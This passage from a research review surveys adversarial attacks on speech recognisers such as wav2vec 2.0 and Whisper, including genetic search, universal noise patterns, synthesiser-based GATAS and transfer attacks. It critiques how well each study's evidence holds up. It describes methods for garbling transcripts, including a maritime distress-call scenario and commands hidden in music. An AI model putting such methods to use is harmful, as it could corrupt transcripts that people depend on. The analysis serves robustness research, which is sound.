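### Genetic search without a target

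Alzantot and colleagues had designed their genetic algorithm for a network that recognises ten words. Olivier and Raj expected that it would be hard to use it to make a large recogniser output a whole target sentence in English, so they dropped the target and rewarded any candidate that raised the model's loss on the correct transcript.

This makes the attacker's task easier, but the search still needs the model's probabilities, and a higher loss doesn't always produce a wrong word. If a candidate lowers the probability of "contract" from 99% to 60%, the search keeps that candidate as an improvement, but the transcript still reads "contract".

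The search ran for 2,000 iterations, four times the maximum in the original attack, on each of 100 utterances from LibriSpeech's "clean" test set. Olivier and Raj capped the change to any one sample at a level corresponding to an average SNR of 20 dB.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | WER under genetic attack | Degradation | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 25.49% | 20.5 points | 5.1 |
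| LSTM CTC | 6.15% | 24.27% | 18.1 points | 3.9 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 21.60% | 17.5 points | 5.3 |
| Transformer CTC | 5.88% | 20.63% | 14.8 points | 3.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 13.19% | 6.9 points | 2.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 16.63% | 13.1 points | 4.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 11.08% | 8.2 points | 3.9 |

In percentage points, the decline is clear. The LSTM models lose 18 to 20 points, the transformers 15 to 17 and the wav2vec models 7 to 13, with no overlap between the three groups. (Olivier and Raj describe the range as 8 to 20 points, but the smallest rise in their own table is 6.9.)

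The pattern mostly disappears when WER under attack is divided by clean WER. The large wav2vec model's errors grow by the same factor as the LSTM CTC model's, and the 960-hour base model's grow by more. The transformer encoder-decoder has the highest ratio. Only the 100-hour wav2vec model has a distinctly low ratio, in large part because its clean WER is the highest of the seven.

The ratios are also less reliable than the differences. Olivier and Raj evaluated most attacks on the whole test set and the slowest ones on 100 utterances, and they don't specify which set the clean WERs come from. If the large wav2vec model had a clean WER of 2% on those 100 utterances instead of 2.85%, its ratio would rise from 3.9 to 5.5, while its degradation would rise only from 8.2 to 9.1 points.

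The sample of 100 utterances is small but large enough to support the main finding. It contains about 2,000 words, at about 20 per utterance. If errors on different words were independent, a WER of 15% would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because errors cluster in difficult sentences, but it could hardly explain the 14-point gap between the LSTM encoder-decoder and the large wav2vec model under attack.

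It could account for part of the oddest result in the table. The two base wav2vec models share an architecture and a pretrained network, but the one trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech lost 6.9 points and the one trained on more lost 13.1. The clean WERs account for 2.7 points of this 6.2-point gap. The other 3.4 come from the attacked recordings, on which the 100-hour model made fewer errors. If the difference is genuine, neither accuracy on clean speech nor the amount of transcribed training speech explains which models resist the attacks best. However, a single pair of models tested on 100 utterances is weak evidence either way.

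Adding a decoder made a smaller difference. The LSTM and transformer encoder-decoders each lost two to three points more than the same encoders did with CTC. This fits Chan and colleagues' observation that one wrong word can cause errors in the words after it, though the gap is close to what chance could produce.

### A rerun in four languages

In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023) used the same attack package to produce altered recordings for testing a detector. They trained LSTM, transformer and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers on English, Mandarin, German or Italian and attacked 100 clips of at most five seconds for each model. The table gives the WER against the model's own transcript of the clean clip, so mistakes the model makes without an attack don't count as damage.

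| Recogniser | Language | Genetic | Kenansville | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | English | 24.5% | 49.8% | 95% |
| LSTM with language model | English | 23.8% | 49.3% | 100% |
| Transformer with language model | English | 17.8% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Transformer | Mandarin | 44.1% | 73.8% | 126% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with language model | Mandarin | 36.2% | 62.4% | 90% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | German | 30.7% | 49.3% | 102% |
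| LSTM | Italian | 41.6% | 73.2% | 121% |

The recordings and the models' accuracy differ between the languages, so only comparisons within a language mean much. In English, the genetic attack did less damage to the transformer than to either LSTM. In Mandarin, it did less to wav2vec 2.0 than to the transformer. Both results agree with the order that Olivier and Raj found.

However, the noise was louder for some models than for others. Pizarro and colleagues report segmental SNR, which averages the decibel values of short frames and is lower than ordinary SNR because pauses lower the average. In English, the genetic attack's segmental SNR averaged 6.5 dB for the LSTM without a language model and 8.8 dB for the transformer. In Mandarin, it averaged 4.4 dB for the transformer and 6.2 dB for wav2vec 2.0. In both languages, the model that resisted better received noise that was about 2 dB quieter,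 which explains some of its advantage.

A limit on each sample can produce this kind of mismatch, since one search may use more of the allowance than another. Olivier and Raj say their limit corresponds to an average of 20 dB but don't give a separate figure for each model, so a similar mismatch may affect their comparison too.

The errors are often near-homophones of the correct words. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* includes a line of verse among its sample transcripts, "the cloud then shewd his golden head and his bright form emerg'd". Under the genetic attack, one recogniser transcribed it as "the cloud then showed he scolded in his right form alone", which has seven errors for twelve words, a WER of 58%. One of the seven is "showed" for the archaic "shewd", which the recogniser might well have written without any attack.

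### How much is the search and how much is the noise

Even unoptimised noise at 20 dB can cause errors. Subtracting the errors caused by random noise at the same level would show how many the genetic search added, but Olivier and Raj did not run this test.

Another of their experiments can serve as a rough substitute. They computed perturbations against a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network and played the results to the other models at 20 dB. The two LSTM models reached WERs of about 23%, only one or two points below their WERs under the genetic attack, so the genetic search seems to have done little more to them than noise designed for a different model. The same noise gave the transformer encoder-decoder a WER of only 8.4%, compared with 21.6% under the genetic attack, so the search did add to the errors on that model.

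The large wav2vec model looks more like the LSTMs, with 10.0% under the misdirected noise and 11.1% under the genetic attack. The misdirected noise is an imperfect substitute, because some of the harm may carry over from one wav2vec model to another. But the figures suggest that the wide gap between the LSTMs and the large wav2vec model mostly reflects a difference in tolerance to noise of any kind, which is useful in a recogniser but different from being hard to attack.

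In tests with ordinary noise rather than attacks, wav2vec 2.0 also had a large advantage. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, added everyday disturbances such as background sounds and echo to 300 LibriSpeech utterances. Among models trained without noisy recordings, WER rose by 2.3 points on wav2vec 2.0, 10.0 on a transformer and 11 to 12 on two recurrent encoder-decoders.

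### Kenansville above and below 20 dB

Olivier and Raj ran Kenansville on all seven models at several noise levels. It did not raise WER significantly at SNRs above 20 dB. Below that level it raised WER more, but they judged that a listener would easily notice the distortion.

Olivier and Raj were cautious about comparing this with the success that Abdullah and colleagues had reported, because the two papers measure distortion differently and use different recordings. The samples that Abdullah and colleagues published sounded worse than LibriSpeech's clean test set even before the attack. Olivier and Raj suggested that Kenansville may work best on speech that is already hard for a recogniser to transcribe.

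The rerun gives this idea some support. When Pizarro and colleagues set Kenansville to 10 dB, it did much more damage to the Italian LSTM (73% WER) than to the English one (50%). The Italian clips came from Common Voice, whose volunteers record in ordinary rooms with background noise and echo, and the Italian model already had a WER of 16% on clean audio. The German wav2vec model is a partial counterexample, because it was also given Common Voice recordings but reached only 49%.

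But recording quality cannot be the whole explanation. Kenansville clearly harmed Deep Speech 2 at 20 dB in Armory's tests and on Sreeram and colleagues' LibriSpeech audiobooks. The attack did almost nothing to that model at 30 dB, so the newer recognisers' resistance above 20 dB distinguishes them from Deep Speech 2 only between roughly 20 and 25 dB.

A louder setting gives a better test because the attack does a lot of damage to every model there. At 10 dB, Sreeram and colleagues found that it added about 73 points to Deep Speech 2's WER. At the same setting, Pizarro and colleagues measured a WER of 50% for their English LSTM and 41% for their English transformer, scored against each model's output on clean audio. The clips and reference transcripts differ, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the newer recognisers seem to depend less on the deleted components.

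The newer models' training, rather than their design, may explain why the attacks do less damage. Pizarro and colleagues trained their models on altered copies of the recordings, including copies with whole frequency bands missing, which is close to what Kenansville does. Abdullah and colleagues had already found that training on speech without its faint components made small recognisers less sensitive to the attack. An LSTM also did much better than Deep Speech 2 here, though both are recurrent, so the improvement doesn't depend on having a transformer.

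### The same models under an attack with gradients

Olivier and Raj also ran the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 utterances. They prepared three target sentences and, for each utterance, used the one closest in length to what the speaker had said.

| Recogniser | Success rate | WER against target | SNR | Degradation under genetic attack at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 16.98% | 14 dB | 20.5 points |
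| LSTM CTC | 91% | 4.63% | 23 dB | 18.1 points |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 0% | 37 dB | 17.5 points |
| Transformer CTC | 100% | 0% | 40 dB | 14.8 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 6.9 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 13.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 100% | 0% | 32 dB | 8.2 points |

Attacks that used gradients made every transformer and wav2vec model produce the attacker's sentence on every utterance, with noise that Olivier and Raj class as imperceptible. On the 960-hour base model, an attacker with gradients controlled every word of the output at 35 dB. The genetic search added only thirteen errors per hundred words to that model's output, even with about thirty times as much noise energy and a much easier goal.

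Which models were weakest depended on the attack. The genetic search did the most damage to the LSTMs, but they were the hardest to control with the gradient-based Carlini-Wagner attack, which failed in a third of its attempts on the LSTM encoder-decoder even with noise at a fifth of the speech's amplitude.

Neither ranking is dependable. In the rerun, Pizarro and colleagues reached the exact target on 97 or 98% of clips with the LSTMs and 99 or 100% with the other models. Pizzi and colleagues attacked two recurrent encoder-decoders that differed in subword vocabulary size and language model. The attack succeeded on 74 to 88% of utterances with one, depending on its training, and on 96 to 99.6% with the other. The LSTMs' resistance evidently depends on details like these and perhaps on the length of the clips.

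The models differed more consistently in how quickly the attacks succeeded. In Pizzi and colleagues' tests, the transformer first produced the target after about 19 iterations on average. The wav2vec models took 155 to 343, depending on how they were trained, and the more resistant of the recurrent models took 323 to 479.

Olivier and Raj also ran untargeted PGD and found transformers harder to attack than LSTMs, the reverse of the order under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They could not explain the contradiction. They also found encoder-decoders harder to attack than encoders alone, and suspected this was because depth can make a network's gradients unreliable for finding its weaknesses. An attack that follows those gradients then fails to find harmful noise even though it exists. The Carlini-Wagner attack is less affected by this problem, which would explain why it still succeeded every time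 on the transformer encoder-decoder.

In the rerun, untargeted PGD at a setting of 25 dB raised WER to at least 90% on all seven recognisers and caused errors in every sentence. The genetic attack had produced WERs between 18% and 44% on the same models. Wav2vec 2.0 did somewhat better than the transformer in Mandarin under both attacks, but its WER under PGD was still too high for the advantage to be useful.

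Whisper was not yet available when this comparison appeared. In a later paper, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that Whisper's strong resistance to random noise did not extend to adversarial noise. At SNRs of 35 to 45 dB, they greatly reduced its accuracy or made it transcribe a sentence of their choice. They also found that they could very easily degrade its multilingual versions by fooling the language detector.

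These success rates assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the target. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran recognisers, including Whisper, at a different numerical precision from the one the attacker had used. This changes only how the computer rounds numbers, but it made the attacks less likely to succeed. Clean WER barely changed for most of the models, including Whisper. Carlini-Wagner noise can therefore be fragile, but its success still shows that quiet, harmful perturbations exist close to the original recording and that the genetic search failed to find them.

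### DeepSpeech was not in the test

None of the seven models is DeepSpeech, which evolutionary search defeated in 2018, so the genetic results are not a direct follow-up to those attacks. The genetic attack added only seven to twenty points across the seven models, including 18 points on the LSTM CTC model, the one most similar to DeepSpeech.

No earlier result provides the missing figure. Taori and colleagues tried to make the model output chosen phrases, Khare and colleagues used louder noise and a different algorithm, and Żelasko and colleagues ran only gradient-based attacks. Olivier and Raj directly measured only the decline from LSTMs to wav2vec 2.0, so any claim of a larger drop from DeepSpeech has to rest on comparisons between papers.

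The attack may not have suited all seven models equally well. Olivier and Raj kept the genetic algorithm's settings fixed, including the temperature $T$, which sets how strongly selection favours the fittest candidates. With $T = 0.1$, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be selected. If the scores on some other model differ by only 0.01, the better candidate is just 1.1 times as likely to be selected, and selection is close to random. Scores based on loss can easily differ in scale between a model that outputs characters and one that chooses from 5,000 pieces of words, so a search that works well on one may select almost at random on the other.

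The attack may also have been stopped too early. With only a single WER after 2,000 iterations, we can't tell whether the damage had levelled off or was still growing. Olivier and Raj stated that they used at least as many iterations as the original attack, but that attack was run on one-second recordings with ten possible answers. A LibriSpeech utterance can last ten seconds or more, so there are many more samples to adjust, and there is no short list of words to push the output towards.

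They also left out stronger query attacks and named the one by Taori and colleagues as a candidate for future work. That attack varies its mutation rate and estimates gradients, which might help on a model where plain mutation stops making progress. The WERs in the genetic table are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with queries could achieve on these models at 20 dB.

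## 2025 and 2026: Evolutionary search against wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper

Olivier and Raj's genetic search altered each recording separately and read the model's loss after every trial. Many real attackers cannot do either. In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) searched for a single noise pattern that would disrupt any recording on wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, and scored each attempt using only the transcript.

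The paper's example is maritime radio. An attacker who wants to garble the automatic transcript of a distress call doesn't know what the speaker will say and has no time for thousands of queries during the call. The attacker can avoid both problems by doing all the querying beforehand to prepare a pattern called a universal perturbation.

### One noise pattern for every recording

The pattern lasts four seconds and repeats until the recording ends. Four seconds of audio contain 64,000 samples, but Reif and colleagues stored one value for every ten samples, so the search had 6,400 numbers to adjust. They also set about 95% of the starting values to zero, which makes the noise come in short bursts. They intended the bursts to resemble consonants such as "p", "t" and "k", which recognisers often mishear, but the method does not match bursts to particular consonants.

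The genetic algorithm kept 100 candidate patterns and ran for 30 generations in the main experiments. In each generation, it added every candidate to ten training recordings and calculated the fitness

$$F(\delta) = \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CER}_i(\delta) - 10\,\max\big(0,\; \bar{M}(\delta) - \alpha\,\bar{M}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{CER}_i$ is the character error rate on recording $i$, which works like WER but counts characters. $\bar{M}$ is the average energy in a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands follow the ear's sense of pitch. The noise allowance $\alpha$ sets the point at which the loudness penalty begins. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty begins when a pattern has half as much energy as the speech.

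One run needs up to 30,000 transcriptions (100 candidates × 30 generations × 10 recordings), and the resulting pattern works on new recordings without further search. Taori and colleagues' attack could take ten times as many transcriptions for a single recording.

The table gives the results on wav2vec 2.0. The SNR column is a rough conversion of the noise allowance and assumes the noise uses all of it. The last column counts recordings with a WER above 20%, which Reif and colleagues treat as a successful attack. Its figures come from the best run at each setting.

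| Noise allowance | Approximate SNR | Mean WER | Degradation | Successes in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.1% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 7 dB | 11.6% | 4.5 points | 40.5% |
| 0.3 | 5 dB | 31.2% | 24.1 points | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 dB | 50.5% | 43.4 points | 86.0% |
| 0.8 | 1 dB | 60.8% | 53.7 points | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 dB | 66.7% | 59.6 points | 92.6% |

These noises are loud, since even the smallest allowance permits about 20 times as much noise energy as an SNR of 20 dB. Yet with that allowance the attack added only 4.5 points to the WER, while Olivier and Raj's genetic search added 7 to 13 points to their wav2vec models at 20 dB. Using one pattern for every recording, with only transcripts as feedback, evidently makes the attack much weaker. The model may have differed too, since its clean WER of 7.1% is higher than that of any wav2vec model Olivier and Raj tested.

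Reif and colleagues also tested ten random patterns, drawn in the same way as the starting population, and found that error rates stayed close to those on clean speech. They concluded that the harm came from what the search had learned rather than from random noise. But the random patterns were probably much quieter than the evolved ones. The starting values had a size setting of 0.02. If they were spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, with 95% of them set to zero, and the speech had a typical amplitude of 0.05, the SNR would be about 26 dB. The evolved patterns could reach an SNR of 3 dB or lower. The comparison did not include random bursts as loud as the evolved patterns, which would show how much the shape of the pattern matters.

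A pattern evolved on a single recording raised the mean WER on other recordings to 39.5%, at an allowance of 0.5. Patterns evolved on 10, 20 and 100 recordings raised it to 50.5%, 36.5% and 45.0% respectively. Reif and colleagues took the success of the single-recording patterns as a sign that wav2vec 2.0 has weaknesses common to all inputs, but, again, loud clicks that interfere with any speech would give much the same result.

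Nineteen people transcribed eight recordings with added clicks, at allowances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, that wav2vec 2.0 had badly mistranscribed. They made far fewer character errors than the model, and most said they could understand the speech with little or no effort. Although they could replay each clip, which a radio operator often can't do, the results rule out the simplest explanation for the model's errors, that the noise had made the speech unintelligible.

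The noise is easy to hear, though, and Reif and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes more obvious as the attack becomes more effective. They expect static on a real radio channel to hide some of it. The attack can also be detected from the transcripts. A small text classifier trained to separate attacked transcripts from clean ones flagged 77% of the attacked ones, and 93% of its flags were correct.

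### Little feedback from Whisper

The same search caused far fewer errors on Whisper base, the second-smallest Whisper model. Reif and colleagues plot the results but don't give a table of WERs, so the size of the gap is hard to state exactly. They report that the model still did somewhat worse on the attacked recordings than on clean ones.

In the plots of fitness over time, fitness on wav2vec 2.0 rose steeply in the first few generations and then levelled off. On Whisper, it started lower, rose slowly in almost a straight line, and levelled off only after many more generations.

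Reif and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback the search gets from each model. When the search uses only transcripts, a candidate that almost changes a word scores no better than one that has no effect. If a model makes mistakes easily, more candidates change the transcript, so the scores separate good patterns from bad ones.

They tested this indirectly by trying each model's patterns on the other. Patterns evolved on Whisper did less harm to wav2vec 2.0 than wav2vec's own patterns did, as one would expect. But patterns evolved on wav2vec 2.0 caused more errors on Whisper, on average, than Whisper's own patterns did. The highest error rates on Whisper still came from its own patterns, so the search sometimes succeeded on Whisper, but less reliably.

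This is direct evidence that the search against Whisper was poor. It could in principle have found the wav2vec patterns, which had the same format as the ones it was testing. Its weak average result therefore understates how much damage this kind of noise can do to Whisper.

Loudness may account for part of the exchange result. On wav2vec 2.0, adding bursts quickly raises the error rate, so the search favours patterns that use the full noise allowance. On Whisper, extra bursts often change nothing, so the patterns may stay quieter. Reif and colleagues do not compare the loudness of the two sets. In Xie and colleagues' tests at 20 dB, even a universal pattern trained with gradients on wav2vec 2.0 barely transferred, raising Whisper-small's WER from about 4% to 4.6%. The evolved patterns could be much louder than that, and their volume may have caused Whisper's errors, rather than anything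 specific to wav2vec 2.0.

Whisper was also more vulnerable when the recordings resembled each other. Reif and colleagues wrote 30 emergency messages in the standard phrases that ships use and converted them to audio with a speech synthesiser. Patterns evolved on these messages caused markedly more errors on both models than the LibriSpeech patterns caused on audiobooks. The result is tentative because it comes from only 30 synthetic clips, but it fits the idea that a universal pattern works best when the attacker can predict roughly what people will say.

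### Whether Whisper is random

Reif and colleagues give another reason why the search performed poorly. They describe Whisper itself as non-deterministic, meaning the same recording can produce different transcripts. In some of their runs, fitness on Whisper rose and then fell in the next generation. The algorithm carries its best patterns over unchanged, so the best score should never fall if the transcripts are repeatable. If they vary, a mediocre pattern can rank first after one lucky transcription, then drop when it is scored again.

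The variation comes from how Whisper picks its words, which the user can control with a setting called temperature. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0, Whisper always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it draws at random, favouring likelier tokens. Radford and colleagues' procedure starts at 0 and raises the temperature when the text looks unreliable, for example because it is very repetitive. Adversarial noise could easily trigger that increase. If Reif and colleagues used this procedure, they would have seen the most randomness on the recordings where the attack was starting to work.

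In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) set the temperature to 0 so that the same audio would always receive the same score. The only remaining variation they mention is minor and comes from graphics processor arithmetic. Whisper is therefore not inherently random in the way Reif and colleagues suggest. An attacker with a copy of the model can remove nearly all of the variation. An attacker without one can submit each recording several times and average the scores, though this takes more queries.

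This does not contradict the other half of the explanation. At temperature 0, a candidate that nearly changes a word still gets the same score as one that does nothing. Whisper's probabilities would show the difference, so running the same search with them would be a good test of the feedback explanation. Reif and colleagues' search used only transcripts.

### Searching inside a speech synthesiser

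Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also had access only to the transcript, and they attacked an even smaller model, Whisper tiny. The search in their system, GATAS, alters speech inside a synthesiser before it becomes sound, rather than adding noise to a recording.

The synthesiser, StyleTTS2, converts a sentence into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and represents each one by 512 numbers that describe its acoustic properties. GATAS generates a random set of numbers with the same average and spread, then blends the two:

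$$h'_i = (1-\kappa_i)\,h_i + \kappa_i\,n_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the normal representation of phoneme $i$, $n_i$ is the random one, and $\kappa_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the phoneme is unchanged, and at 1 the random numbers replace it. The search adjusts only the weights, so it has to choose 30 numbers for a sentence with 30 phonemes, while a three-second waveform has 48,000 samples. The synthesiser then turns the blended representation into audio, which usually sounds like speech because the synthesiser has learned to produce speech.

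An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate on two measures. The first is the share of the sentence's content words that survive in the transcript, ignoring common words such as "the" and "on". The second is PESQ, the automatic sound-quality measure that Wu and Rajan used, which here compares the altered speech with the synthesiser's normal output. As in Khare and colleagues' attack, the algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. It maintains 100 candidates for up to 100 generations, a maximum of 10,000 queries, and stops early if a candidate loses at least half of the content words and has a PESQ score of about 3.5 or higher.

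Wilbrand Peña and colleagues compared GATAS with three other attacks on 100 short sentences from the Harvard collection, which engineers designed to measure how well people understand speech. The first used the same evolutionary algorithm but blended the finished waveform with random noise. The second was SMACK, a 2023 attack by Yu and colleagues that alters prosody (such as rhythm and intonation) using genetic search and estimated gradients. The third was white-box PGD.

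Ten people rated ten clips from each method for sound quality and for how coherent the spoken content was, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Transcript changed | Character-level change | Sound quality | Coherence | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| GATAS | 98% | 0.047 | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 |
| Waveform search | 99% | 0.695 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 |
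| SMACK | 100% | 0.191 | 1.31 | 1.57 | 300 |
| White-box PGD | 100% | 0.157 | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 |

Waveform search and SMACK changed almost every transcript but severely degraded the sound quality. GATAS changed nearly as many and kept the quality close to that of unaltered speech. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that the choice of search space matters more than either the optimisation algorithm or access to the model's internals.

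The comparison with waveform search is the best support for the first claim because the two methods share an algorithm, but the setup handicapped the waveform version. GATAS starts with random weights between 0 and 1. If the waveform search starts the same way, its first candidates are about half random noise, and it has to work back towards clean audio. Olivier and Raj's genetic search instead limited every change to keep the noise at about 20 dB. A crude start harms GATAS much less because the synthesiser turns almost any blend into something that sounds like speech. The experiment shows that a synthesiser makes a simple search much more effective, but it provides little evidence of how well a careful waveform search would do against Whisper tiny.

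SMACK was also at a disadvantage. It was designed to produce a chosen transcript on recognisers from before transformers, and Wilbrand Peña and colleagues made it untargeted but kept its original settings. They suspect that the loss of a target explains much of its poor performance. It used 300 queries per sentence, about a seventeenth of GATAS's average, although the two took almost the same time to run. The results of this adapted version on Whisper therefore do not show the limit of what changes in prosody can do.

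The claim about access to internals is weaker still. PGD altered the waveform and GATAS altered phonemes, so the two differ in search space as well as in access to gradients. GATAS also optimised sound quality directly and could stop once it was good enough. PGD ran with fixed settings from earlier work and no early stopping, so it may have added more noise than it needed. PGD still caused over three times as much character-level change as GATAS. It used 200 queries and 16 seconds of computing per sentence, compared with 222 seconds for GATAS. A fairer test would follow gradients through the synthesiser and optimise the same two measures as GATAS.

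### What counts as success on Whisper tiny

The 98% success rate counts any change in the transcript, not just changes that met the stricter stopping rule. Even a modest change can meet that rule. In one published example, Whisper transcribed "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" as "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". Two of the four content words are wrong, which is just enough to meet the rule, but the WER is only 20%. In another example, "The boy was there when the sun rose" became "The people who was there were the sunrobes", a WER of 62.5%.

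The typical change seems to have been smaller than in either example. If the character-level figure of 0.047 is a share of the characters, it means about two characters in a sentence of 40. "Caesar" and "Heiks" alone account for about seven. An average this small is hard to reconcile with losing half the content words, so many runs may have ended without meeting the stopping rule. Whisper tiny may also mistranscribe some of these sentences without any attack, but Wilbrand Peña and colleagues do not give its error rate on the unaltered speech.

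It is also unclear whether the transcripts are wrong. GATAS changes how the synthesiser pronounces each phoneme. If the altered clip sounds more like "Caesar" than "season", Whisper has transcribed it correctly and the error is the synthesiser's. Asking listeners to write down what they heard, as Reif and colleagues did, would settle this, but the participants here only rated the clips. Clear, fluent speech with one word replaced could still score well on both scales. With only 100 ratings of each, the coherence scores for GATAS, PGD and unaltered speech are too close together to help.

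Even with these doubts, GATAS undermines the general claim that attacks without gradients can fool Whisper only by making the audio sound terrible. An attacker who sees only transcripts can find natural-sounding speech that Whisper tiny gets wrong, provided that listeners hear the intended words. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings about added noise, because GATAS doesn't add noise to an existing recording and so has no SNR to compare with that of the genetic attack or Kenansville.

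The method also suits a different attacker, one who releases a synthetic voice message and wants to keep certain words out of an automatic transcript. Abdullah and colleagues' dissident could not use it on a live phone call, because it needs the whole sentence in advance and thousands of queries. The attacker would also need a synthesiser that can imitate the speaker's voice, but Wilbrand Peña and colleagues used one trained on a single speaker.

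*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also moves the search away from the waveform, but it uses gradients. Its attack alters speech features learned through self-supervised training and turns them back into sound, using Whisper-small as a surrogate. On other recognisers, it reports a WER 26.6 points higher than the best earlier attack it compares. Moving away from the waveform seems to help attackers with and without gradients, which makes it harder to credit GATAS's success to evolutionary search.

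Both Whisper studies tested small versions of the model, which limits what their results can show about larger ones. According to Radford and colleagues, Whisper tiny has 39 million parameters and Whisper base has 74 million, while the largest version has 1.55 billion. The larger versions make fewer errors on ordinary speech and, by Reif and colleagues' reasoning, should give a search even less feedback.

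### Learning where the transcript changes

Other attackers have tried to learn more from each query. In *A Black-Box Speech Adversarial Attack Method Based on Enhanced Neural Predictors*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked a transformer recogniser from SpeechBrain, the toolkit Olivier and Raj had used. They also relied on transcripts alone. Their method avoids the problem of equal scores by measuring how much noise it takes to change the transcript.

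The attacker picks a direction, meaning a fixed noise shape, and makes it louder in steps until the transcript changes, then narrows down the exact point by repeatedly halving the interval. The loudness at that point is the distance, a graded number that can distinguish two noise shapes even if both are harmless at low volume. The attacker trains a small neural network to predict this distance from the shape, uses it to find a promising new shape, measures that shape's true distance on the recogniser, adds the result to the training data and repeats.

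The attack is only borderline gradient-free, because it uses gradients through its own predictor, though none from any recogniser.

Zhang and colleagues report that they changed the transcript in 96.9% of cases at an average SNR of 32.5 dB, but their other measurements suggest that the noise was much louder. The reported correlation between the original and altered recordings is 0.9732, which converts to an SNR of about 12.5 dB, while noise at 32.5 dB can't bring the correlation below about 0.9997. A few very noisy recordings could have lowered the average correlation, but the average PESQ score was only 1.26, far below the 3.0 that Wu and Rajan count as good. If the reported success rate and SNR were both right, they would seriously challenge the view that query-only attacks need loud noise on newer models.

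The attack needed more queries as the noise got quieter, averaging 539 for a perturbation size of 0.01, 2,671 for 0.005 and 4,374 for 0.001. NP-Attack, the method it builds on, needed 551, 2,896 and 4,570, so the new predictor saved only 2 to 8 percent of the queries. As with Kenansville and GATAS, any wrong transcript counted as a success, even a single-word change such as "well" to "whale".

In *Physics‐in‐the‐Loop Evolutionary Adversarial Attack to Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Akagaki, Tajima and Ono (2026) also use evolutionary search and assume that the attacker sees only the recogniser's final output. They aim to expose threats in practical environments, not only in digital files.

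Some attacks on commercial services do not depend on this kind of search. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) hides voice commands in music and tests them on five commercial recognition services and three voice assistants. In a study with 200 people, 55.6% took the altered music for ordinary audio. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) uses a transfer attack, computing altered speech on other systems and then playing it to services from iFlytek, ByteDance and OpenAI.

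## 2022 to 2026: Using gradients from another model

An attacker who can't compute gradients through the target can often compute them through a model that resembles it. Anyone can download wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or Whisper, and many organisations build private recognisers by fine-tuning one of them. An attacker can then use the public model as the surrogate in a transfer attack on the private one.

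For quiet noise $\delta$, the change in the target's error is roughly

$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) \approx \nabla_x L_t(x)\cdot\delta$$

an approximation that Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use to analyse these attacks. The right-hand side multiplies the target's slope at each sample by the noise at that sample and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know the target's slopes, so they choose noise that makes the same sum large for the surrogate. If the slopes of the two models tend to agree, the target's error rises as well. If they are unrelated, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the noise does little more harm than random hiss.

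### Models with a common encoder

Olivier and Raj measured how well noise transferred between pairs of the recognisers they had attacked with the genetic search. They computed the noise on one model, using untargeted PGD at 25 dB or the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, and tested it on another. The last column gives the WER against the attacker's sentence, so a lower figure means more control over the transcript.

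| Surrogate | Target | Clean WER | WER under PGD | WER against attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder (same encoder) | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours (same pretrained encoder) | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours (same pretrained encoder) | 3.5% | 84.4% | 61.1% |
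| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |
| LSTM CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |

PGD ruined the transcript whenever the two models had the same encoder or had started from the same pretrained encoder. It did less damage between other pairs, but still added 9 to 43 points.

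Making another model output a sentence chosen by the attacker was harder. Very little of that sentence transferred between the two LSTM models, even though they share an encoder. More of it transferred between wav2vec models, even from the large model to the base one, although the two have different architectures and started from different weights. Olivier and Raj believed this was the first targeted attack to transfer between speech recognisers.

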